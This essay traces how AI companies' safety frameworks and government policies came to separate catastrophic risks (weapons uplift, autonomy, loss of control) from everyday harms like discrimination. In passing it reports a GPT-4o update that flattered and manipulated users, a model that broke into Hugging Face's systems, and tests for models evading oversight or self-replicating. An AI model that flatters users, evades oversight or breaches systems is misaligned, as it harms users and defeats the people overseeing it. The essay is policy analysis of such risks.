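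Google DeepMind's Toby Shevlane and twenty colleagues treated misuse and autonomy together in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023). They proposed that developers check new models for nine dangerous capabilities. Some, such as hacking and help with acquiring weapons, would be useful to a criminal or a hostile state. Others, such as deception, awareness of its own situation and the ability to spread copies of itself, could let a model escape control. The list also included persuasion and political strategy. They considered harm extreme if it was on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

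The author lists of these papers overlap considerably, and a small number of people carried ideas from one paper to the next. Five of the 21 people who wrote the 2023 paper had also written the 2018 report on malicious use: Sebastian Farquhar, Ben Garfinkel, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and Allan Dafoe. Another, Christiano, had co-written *Concrete Problems*. The 21 also included Bengio and the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who is better known for work on the ethics of AI, so the group was wider than the community.

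### The first three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 19 September 2023, based its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. The policy therefore treated misuse and autonomy as separate reasons for stronger safeguards.

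Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise, particularly on tests for autonomy, and said that ARC Evals' framework for such policies had inspired Anthropic's approach. Anthropic's leaders had also worked on the earlier papers. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and both he and his co-founder Clark had contributed to the 2018 report.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Aleksander Madry, who led the Preparedness team, was an MIT professor best known for research on protecting models from deliberately misleading inputs. The framework's threshold for economic damage was already hundreds of billions of dollars, the same order of magnitude that Shevlane and colleagues had named seven months earlier. One of their co-authors, Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. OpenAI seems more likely to have borrowed the figure than to have matched it by coincidence,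 although people often choose round numbers.

OpenAI's inclusion of persuasion complicates the critique, because persuasion is close to misinformation, one of the everyday harms that critics think the community left out. However, OpenAI was concerned with the most severe forms of persuasion, and it dropped the category in 2025.

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. Dafoe, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute when he contributed to the 2018 report, introduced it with Anca Dragan and Helen King. Dragan had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, when she was a professor at Berkeley. The framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It included machine learning research because a model that could speed up AI development might make every other danger arrive sooner.

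| Category | Earlier sources outside the community | Texts by its members, often with others | Place in the first frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction and loss of control | Turing, Wiener, Good | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | A reason for testing, not a separate category |
| Misuse uplift | UN arms commission, biologists, computer-security specialists, Urbina and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues, Shevlane and colleagues | Anthropic: catastrophic misuse. OpenAI: weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion. Google DeepMind: biosecurity, cybersecurity |
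| Autonomy | Good, Ryan's novel, computer worms | ARC Evals, Shevlane and colleagues | Anthropic: low-level autonomous abilities. OpenAI: model autonomy. Google DeepMind: autonomy, machine learning research |

### How well the critique fits each category

On extinction, the critique is wrong about who wrote the first texts but largely right about who passed the ideas on. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues began *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by crediting Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser hoped his timeline would help people judge how often others reach conclusions about AI risk independently. He thought the ideas had mostly "passed from mind to mind" and changed along the way. The community was one of the groups that passed them on, and for years it was probably the most active.

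The community also had early access to people who could act on the idea. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Legg had already written about superintelligence, so their concern about AI may not have come from Yudkowsky. The idea would also have survived without the community. Russell had raised the question in 1995, and Hinton said in 2023 that the rapid progress of language models had changed his mind about the danger. But without Bostrom and Yudkowsky, AI companies would probably have started discussing loss of control later, perhaps only after systems such as ChatGPT had alarmed well-known scientists.

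The critique is weakest on misuse. Governments had singled out the same weapons for 75 years, and specialists in chemical and biological defence were asking about AI before any company had a framework. National-security officials would very likely have demanded tests of whether AI could help with such weapons whatever effective altruists thought, which is enough to refute the strong version of the critique for misuse.

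The community may have had more influence over which misuses companies chose to address. The 2018 report covered drones and surveillance as well as hacking, but the first frameworks concentrated on threats that could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. That focus matches both Bostrom's way of ranking risks and the traditional distinction between weapons of mass destruction and other weapons, so one can't tell from the texts which guided the companies.

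The evidence of influence is much stronger for autonomy. An organisation at the centre of the community designed the early tests, and Anthropic credited that organisation. Outsiders had imagined programs that copied themselves but had not made a model's release depend on whether it could do this. Anthropic's leaders also appear to have accepted the category because they shared the community's fear of losing control. It is less clear why OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepted it, although the leaders of both companies had signed the extinction statement.

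Ordinary product testing might eventually have led companies to examine autonomy, because a business that sells AI agents needs to know what they do unsupervised. But its testers would more naturally check whether an agent deletes a customer's files than whether it can rent a server and copy itself there.

Another check is to compare organisations with and without a community's members, as Haas advised. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and its first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not autonomy. This is consistent with misuse having support well beyond the community and autonomy depending more on its members. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have few obvious ties to effective altruism, published frameworks the same month. Microsoft included advanced autonomy and Amazon included automated AI research.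 But by then both could copy categories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their choices are weak evidence of whether they would have thought of autonomy themselves.

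## How companies sorted everyday harms

None of the first three frameworks covered discrimination or privacy, but two of the companies that wrote them had already studied both. Almost two years before the first framework, 23 researchers at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper described 21 risks from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking to a humanlike system, and wider effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. Malicious use included fraud and illegitimate surveillance as well as help with cyberattacks and weapons.

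The DeepMind list by Weidinger and colleagues left out the dangers that came to dominate the frameworks. It excluded risks that depended on abilities several years away, including those of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, and referred readers to the separate literature on existential risk and AI safety. *Concrete Problems* had made much the same division in 2016, but it covered AI safety and set aside everyday harms. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many earlier lists, took the DeepMind list as a starting point, partly because it was among the most cited.

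When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its system card, a report on how the company tested the model, listed twelve risks of both kinds. They included privacy, disinformation, economic impacts and unfair treatment of different groups, as well as weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". Nine months later, OpenAI's first framework set thresholds for roughly four of the twelve and none for the rest. It covered weapons, cybersecurity, emergent behaviour (now called autonomy) and influence operations (under persuasion).

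By August 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* treated "today's safety challenges" and "frontier risks" as separate subjects. OpenAI's testers still looked for everyday harms such as bias, misinformation and content about self-harm, but the card stated limits on release and development only for risks scored under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under those limits, OpenAI could not release a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, or develop one further if it scored above "high".

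### What a threshold requires and what a usage policy requires

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI rates a new model's ability High if tests show that it could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards in place before releasing the model and strong security while developing it. If a model has an ability rated Critical, such as helping an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

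If an employer uses the same model to screen job applicants and it favours one race, no threshold applies. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it concentrated on stereotyping and demeaning language rather than on who gets jobs or loans. It found, for example, that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI's usage policies banned the model from high-risk government decisions, such as those about policing and asylum, and in GPT-4's system card it called for careful checks across groups wherever the model influenced people's opportunities. Much of that checking falls to the employer or to the firm that builds the hiring tool, and neither controls how OpenAI trains the model.

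| Where OpenAI puts a harm | Examples | What OpenAI or its users must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | OpenAI adds safeguards before release or halts development |
| Standard safety tests | Suicide and self-harm; since October 2025, emotional reliance | OpenAI tests each new model |
| Model Spec (rules for how models behave) | Political manipulation | OpenAI trains models to follow the rules |
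| Usage policies | Government decisions about policing and asylum | Users comply, and OpenAI investigates misuse |

The rules for everyday harms are weaker mainly because they seldom specify a result that would stop a launch. They do more in one respect, because they apply to conversations people are having now, while a severe-risk threshold has no effect until a model reaches it. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it said its tests had shown that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

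Thresholds also leave companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI's leaders can reject the review group's advice. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. A member of GovAI, an AI policy research group, complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google's framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

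### Persuasion out, manipulation in

Of the categories in OpenAI's first framework, persuasion came closest to an everyday harm. OpenAI (2025) still listed it on 7 February 2025, but the company removed it in the 15 April revision. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) instead assigned persuasion to the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked risk.

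A risk must meet five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI did not specify which of these persuasion failed. Persuasion had been measurable, since it was in a framework that scored models. An old kind of harm counts as "net new" if AI makes it possible on a new scale or at a new cost. Personalised propaganda and a hiring model that thousands of employers use at once might both qualify.

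The last criterion is harder to meet. People must feel the harm immediately, or there must be no feasible way to put it right. Public opinion usually shifts slowly, and a court can compensate a job applicant whom an employer unfairly rejected. Many everyday harms would fail this criterion even if they affected large numbers of people.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories while others objected to the removal of persuasion. OpenAI's revision also moved autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had tested, from the risks with thresholds to the subjects for further research. This is some evidence against the view that OpenAI simply followed the AI safety community, although AI that improves itself, another of the community's concerns, kept its thresholds.

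Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later. On 22 September 2025, it announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, resulting in harm "at severe scale". Neither a chatbot that gets facts wrong nor most ordinary misinformation would meet that definition.

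A Google DeepMind representative told the news site Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a later study, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to different AI conditions or to a comparison group without AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The company still called the threshold "exploratory", but the tests show that a company can look for a frontier risk by experimenting on people, which many technical researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey were reluctant to do.

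OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to comply with new laws. The framework sets tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argued that companies can deal with influence operations better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for detection, since an influence operation depends on what many accounts do together. But without tiers, OpenAI has no stated level of manipulative ability that would require stronger safeguards.

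### Self-harm and emotional reliance

OpenAI identified the danger of emotional reliance on chatbots well before it routinely tested for it. Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) quotes the company's observation that some early testers' language might show they were "forming connections with the model".

On 25 April 2025, ten days after revising its framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health, but it had no test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet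 part of the release process. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. This promise is more demanding in one respect than the framework, which allows thresholds only for measurable risks.

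OpenAI's standard tests for future models already covered suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Though small, that share amounts to about 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

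The new tests also produced scores specific enough for a company to set a pass mark. OpenAI reported that, in difficult conversations, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable responses from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health, but only from 78% to 79% for threatening hate speech. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

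Psychological harm might meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which includes thousands of deaths or grave injuries and does not require them to result from one event. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths, but gives deaths from "a single incident" as its example. A chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate deaths would fall outside that example.

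### Where the boundary stood in late 2026

According to Silva and Oduro, most frameworks still set no point at which a company must act because a model performs worse for one racial group, spreads racial stereotypes widely, or disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice.

Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA, which makes AI models as well as chips, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such a risk. A review is weaker than a halt to development, but the rule shows that a company can attach a formal duty to a harm spread across many people. Cohere covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. Both companies sell largely to other businesses, whose lawyers worry about discrimination claims. That may explain the exceptions better than any difference in values.

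Google changed its framework again in April 2026, adding "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These levels require a proportionate assessment and response. This lower threshold could have covered everyday harms, but the first two tracked levels concern weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to hide what it is doing, according to the GovAI commentary.

OpenAI has changed the terms it uses for some everyday harms. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed young people's safety under "Safety", alongside frontier risks, and listed deepfakes and job losses under "AI resilience". No heading mentioned discrimination. Psychological harm to young users has therefore moved closer to the centre of what OpenAI calls safety than racial bias has.

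The thresholds have had practical effects. By May 2026 OpenAI had treated some models as having crossed one because it could not rule out that they had. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August OpenAI paused work on its Astra model because the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company also said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which it had drafted in 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework, the first for any OpenAI model, and said that release would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI had no comparable rule requiring it to stop work on a model found to be biased.

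### The 2024 dispute over a wider "safety"

Some people who cared about everyday harms still wanted to keep them out of "safety". In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives ridiculed the company. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that, in the argument that followed, one person at a meeting of White House advisers feared that a broader definition would make AI safety sound like "woke AI" and so endanger work on the risks of biological weapons.

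Yudkowsky wanted separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, because they were different problems. He also suspected that bias researchers were broadening every term for anti-extinction work to kill that work. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name the harm they meant. The investor Mike Solana thought the confusion helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" gain influence.

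Alondra Nelson replied that academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams had defined AI safety work first, and had always defined it broadly. In her view, Britain's new AI Safety Institute had narrowed it to technical questions about future systems. The DeepMind taxonomy gives her some support, since Weidinger and colleagues wanted to broaden discussion of "AI safety and ethics" together. Albergotti, however, reports that for most of the previous decade, "AI safety" had been an informal term used by a small group worried about catastrophe. Both could be right if Nelson was describing the work itself rather than the use of the term.

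Albergotti argued for separation by analogy, saying that the American workplace safety agency does not also police discrimination or carbon emissions and would do its job worse if it did. But another federal agency enforces the law against discrimination at work. The analogy supports putting bias and biological weapons in different documents, though it doesn't justify letting companies stop a release under only one of them.

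The backlash cannot have caused the original split, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their frameworks in 2023. It could have discouraged Google from including discrimination in May 2024, or any company from adding it later. OpenAI removed persuasion three months after President Trump took office, which also fits that explanation. But Google added manipulation under the same president, and neither company gave politics as a reason.

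Lazar and Nelson had argued that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with current harms. The same article contains a small piece of evidence on this. Google told *Wired* that it had moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its trust-and-safety team. The move could weaken the group's independence, but it was a transfer rather than a 90% cut, and it enlarged the kind of team that Lazar and Nelson said companies were cutting.

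Teams that work on catastrophe have not been secure either. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. To show that companies moved resources between everyday and catastrophic harms, critics would need several years of staff numbers for both kinds of team.

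### Which explanations fit

Companies may have seen no need to promise anything about discrimination because the law already forbids it, which would help explain why NVIDIA refers to "unlawful" discrimination. But the law also forbids biological attacks and hacking, which the frameworks cover. Legal responsibility doesn't explain the difference either, since much of discrimination law applies to the employer who uses the model, just as a terrorist is responsible for an attack.

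The logic of thresholds explains more of how companies sorted these harms. A developer can test for help with weapons before release, and a single attack could be disastrous, whereas bias in hiring often appears only once an employer uses the model. Bias still warrants a trigger, but one designed for harms that appear in use. In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb that a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's is generally evidence of adverse impact in hiring. A developer could require customers to report selection rates and suspend a hiring product that failed this test.

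Cost alone is a poor explanation. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models for dangerous activity adds about 20% to the computing they need. The company accepted this increase after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it also paused training for about two weeks.

A better explanation is that some promises would have restricted companies sooner than others. In 2023, a promise to act if a model became dangerous enough to help make a weapon required little immediate change, because companies did not think their models were that capable. A promise not to release a model that treated groups unequally might have applied immediately, since OpenAI had already found that GPT-4 performed differently for some demographic groups. It could also have given evidence to people suing the company, and Strauss and colleagues suggested that the same concern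 might explain why little research on deployed products is published. This explanation fits the dates well, but it is hard to prove because no company is likely to give it as a reason. It also does not explain why OpenAI later added emotional reliance to its standard tests, a decision to which public embarrassment over the sycophantic model probably contributed.

The remaining possible explanation is the community's priorities. These don't explain why companies dropped persuasion, which Shevlane and colleagues had listed as a dangerous capability, or why OpenAI removed its threshold for autonomous replication. They may explain the form of the frameworks better than the list of harms. METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its approach began with abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Companies then had a ready-made way to make commitments on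 weapons and autonomy, but nobody had persuaded them to adopt an equivalent for bias. Without METR's proposal, companies might have taken longer to set a release threshold for weapons, and they probably still wouldn't have set one for discrimination.

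## How governments chose which risks to write into policy and law

When governments began to write policy on frontier AI in autumn 2023, they singled out much the same dangers as the companies had. They could have sorted the risks differently, since they had no chatbot to defend in court and many already enforced laws on discrimination and privacy. At first, they can't simply have copied the companies' frameworks, because only Anthropic had published one when Britain's AI Safety Summit met that November. But they could have drawn on the papers and tests behind the frameworks, or had reasons of their own.

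### Britain's summit and its critics

Britain held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's guide to its scope, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether physical, psychological or economic. That definition covers a biased hiring model, but officials chose to concentrate on misuse, such as help with biological attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They thought existing international talks and national policies could deal better with misinformation, bias and mass automation.

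That argument had some merit. The Council of Europe, one of the bodies the officials named, opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, whereas Bletchley produced only a political declaration. However, the treaty lets each country decide how to apply its principles to private companies, so it may do little for someone treated unfairly by a company's product.

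More than 100 organisations objected in an open letter before the summit began. The letter, which its organisers describe in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), complained that the government had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. UNI Global Union, which signed it, quotes its description of the summit as "a closed-door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The signatories blamed the companies, accusing them of trying to shape the rules for their own products. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that most of the civil-society groups in town met separately at the British Library because they were not invited to the summit.

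The word "frontier" came partly from the companies. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and in September Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" a moving target that kept existing models out of regulation. His objection applies to the Forum's definition, which covered only models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Britain's definition instead covered models that "match or exceed" those capabilities, which brought the best current models within the summit's scope.

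Britain also had a diplomatic reason for its choice. CSIS points out that biological weapons were easy common ground, because almost all the countries at Bletchley belonged to the treaty that bans them. (CSIS says all of them did, but Israel has never joined.) On cyberattacks, the summit discussed mainly criminals and other non-state groups, which avoided an argument between China, which Britain had invited, and the United States, which saw China as a major cyber threat. Surveillance would probably have been a much harder subject, since several governments present used AI for it.

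*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covered both kinds of risk but gave more weight to frontier risks. In it, 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important" and said they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments put loss of control on the agenda, but their delegates did not agree that it was close or adopt the community's more alarming forecasts. CSIS quotes the summit's conclusion that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and did not present an existential risk.

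### Kamala Harris's wider definition

US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. A White House briefing note in the American Presidency Project (2023) lists "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's goals. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said safety meant addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. She suggested that it is existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition.

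Harris also changed what "existential" meant for catastrophic risks, citing cyberattacks and biological weapons but not AI escaping human control. In Wang's reading, Harris challenged the summit's framing by asking, in effect, "safety for whom?"

Some people who shared Harris's concerns still disliked her solution. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), of the research institute Data & Society, argues that politicians like the phrase because it unites people worried about extinction with people worried about present harms, but that it may limit the remedies they consider. Chen compares it to President Truman's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans, by which he meant protection from white mobs. On the account Chen follows, that promise led to more modern police forces and left state violence unchallenged. Similarly, "safe AI" might lead to audits of surveillance software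 when critics want less surveillance. On this view, adding discrimination to the definition of safety would not satisfy every critic, because some reject testing and standards as the main remedy.

### The American order of 2023

Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

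- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

The think tank CNAS (2023) published comments from experts including Paul Scharre, who had helped write the 2018 report on malicious use. The commentary describes all three as potential national security risks, including the evasion of human control, which entered policy largely through AI safety research.

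The same order had a separate principle on equity and civil rights, which warned about discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare". Biden gave everyday harms a large place in AI policy, but mostly outside the principle that AI must be "safe and secure". The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. For models trained mainly on biological data, the computing threshold for reporting was a thousandth of the one for other models. To address discrimination, the order relied mainly on agencies to issue guidance and enforce existing law. This approach wasn't necessarily weaker, since civil-rights law carries penalties and the reporting rule did not allow the government to stop a release.

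Some opponents of regulation see the reporting rule as the community's work. A post on the blog From the New World quotes an argument that reporting thresholds based on computing power "bore the mark of doomer thought". Some evidence supports this view. In December 2023 *Politico* reported that RAND, which had received Open Philanthropy money that year, had helped shape the order. Nobody has made a similar case about the civil-rights provisions, which built on Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

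In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that writes technical standards, published a guide to the risks of generative AI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* lists the guide's twelve risk categories, which include weapons information, data privacy, environmental impacts and "harmful bias and homogenization". Weapons information comes first only because the list is alphabetical. NIST suggested more than 200 actions, all voluntary.

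NIST's guide shows that a government could put bias and weapons in the same list. But the guide set no thresholds, so NIST never had to decide which of the twelve risks justified holding back a model. OpenAI had shortened its own list in 2023, once a risk on it could stop a release.

### What ministers and companies agreed at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU repeated Harris's phrase "full spectrum" in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). But they named only two capabilities that could pose "severe risks", and the wording suggests where each came from. One was helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, for which the ministers cited the treaties that ban such weapons and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on keeping them from terrorists.

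The other was a model's ability to evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation". ARC Evals had used that exact phrase for its tests nine months earlier. No treaty contained it, and ministers are unlikely to have chosen the same four words independently. The phrase is some of the clearest evidence that the community's work reached governments, because it meets the test of borrowed wording. It doesn't show who put the phrase into the draft, or whether the ministers shared the fear behind it.

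China had joined the Bletchley declaration but did not sign the Seoul statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese representatives attended and took part in the discussions.

The day before, sixteen companies had accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. That explains why Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks that month. Through the commitments, the governments spread a practice that began with a few companies to firms in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments did not say which risks were severe, so the companies chose the categories themselves. Each company was also to set its own thresholds, with advice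 from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

Later texts were more specific:

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Everyday harms | Minimum size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024), not binding | Chemical and biological weapons | Evading human oversight, including by self-replication | Covered by "full spectrum", but not named as severe | None |
| EU code of practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks | People unable to direct, change or shut down a model | Manipulation always assessed; discrimination, privacy and others only considered | No number |
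| California's SB 53 (2025), binding | Expert-level help with the same four kinds of weapon | Evading control; cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight | None | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | The same four kinds of weapon | Crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | None | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
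| International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review | Weapons, cyberattacks, scams, manipulation | Listed with unreliability as a "malfunction" | Jobs and human autonomy, as "systemic risks" | None |

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review for governments. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so it covers far more than the laws do. But the 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks at the frontier and dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on bias and privacy. Independent experts write the report with advice from a panel that governments nominate, so it is weaker evidence of what governments want than a law is.

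### How discrimination moved through the EU code

The European Union is the best place to see who wanted which risks included, because the drafters of its code of practice, which tells companies how to comply with the AI Act, published successive versions. The Act, which became law in 2024, defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the most advanced general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU market. The possible effects it names include harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights organisation CDT, points out that the Act's explanatory text also mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Elected legislators had therefore treated discrimination as a possible frontier risk before work on the code began.

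The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. By the third draft, in March 2025, the chairs had moved it to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", along with other risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Civil-society groups protested in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), which sets out three reasons for the change and answers each:

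1. Many companies already used safety frameworks, so following them would make compliance easier. The groups replied that nearly all of those frameworks left out human rights, so they could not satisfy the Act.
2. Risks to rights arise mainly when another business builds a product from the model. The groups replied that training and fine-tuning also create them, and that the Act makes model developers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties other businesses have.
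3. Systemic risks must come from advanced capabilities. The groups replied that the Act also covers risks from a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it.

The first reason is the clearest evidence that company frameworks influenced a government text. If members of the community helped write the frameworks, and officials then copied them for convenience, the community's categories could enter the law without officials sharing its beliefs. The groups also suspected a commercial motive, fearing that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign it.

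The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) makes the industry's case for short lists of risks. It recommends frameworks especially for risks that a new model makes worse than existing tools do and that could severely affect public safety and security. This rule is reasonable for frameworks, but European legislators had already written a broader rule.

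Legislators who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission in protest, and the final code of July 2025 partly met the objections. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies always to assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also list other possible systemic risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and child sexual abuse material.

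A company that finds its model favours one race in hiring must therefore consider whether this is a systemic risk. But it could decide that the risk is not "specific to" advanced capabilities, since simpler software can also discriminate, and do nothing more about it under the code. It cannot dismiss the risk of biological weapons in this way. Discrimination moved from the required list to an optional one, then to a list of risks that companies must consider but can reject.

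The people involved don't divide neatly into the community and its critics. The chairs and vice-chairs included Bengio and Markus Anderljung, whose organization, GovAI, grew out of Bostrom's institute, but also Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which also work on catastrophic risks from AI, signed the protest letter, so at least some people who worry about catastrophe wanted discrimination back in the code.

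The treatment of harmful manipulation suggests that governments sometimes influenced companies. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but the drafters kept harmful manipulation on the code's required list in July. Two months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold with the same name. The timing suggests the code encouraged the change, although Google may have planned it already.

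### California kept the categories and dropped the remedies

SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is the strongest case of direct authorship. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, was one of its official sponsors. An article quoted on the blog From the New World claims that the centre and its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the bill "in all but name" and notes that the centre had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. The blog's author opposed the bill, but the sponsorship is public record.

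The same post argues that the bill's supporters first warned of extinction, then switched to bioterrorism when they met resistance. If so, they were adapting to what legislators already feared, which suggests the community had more success getting a bill written than persuading politicians to share its main concern.

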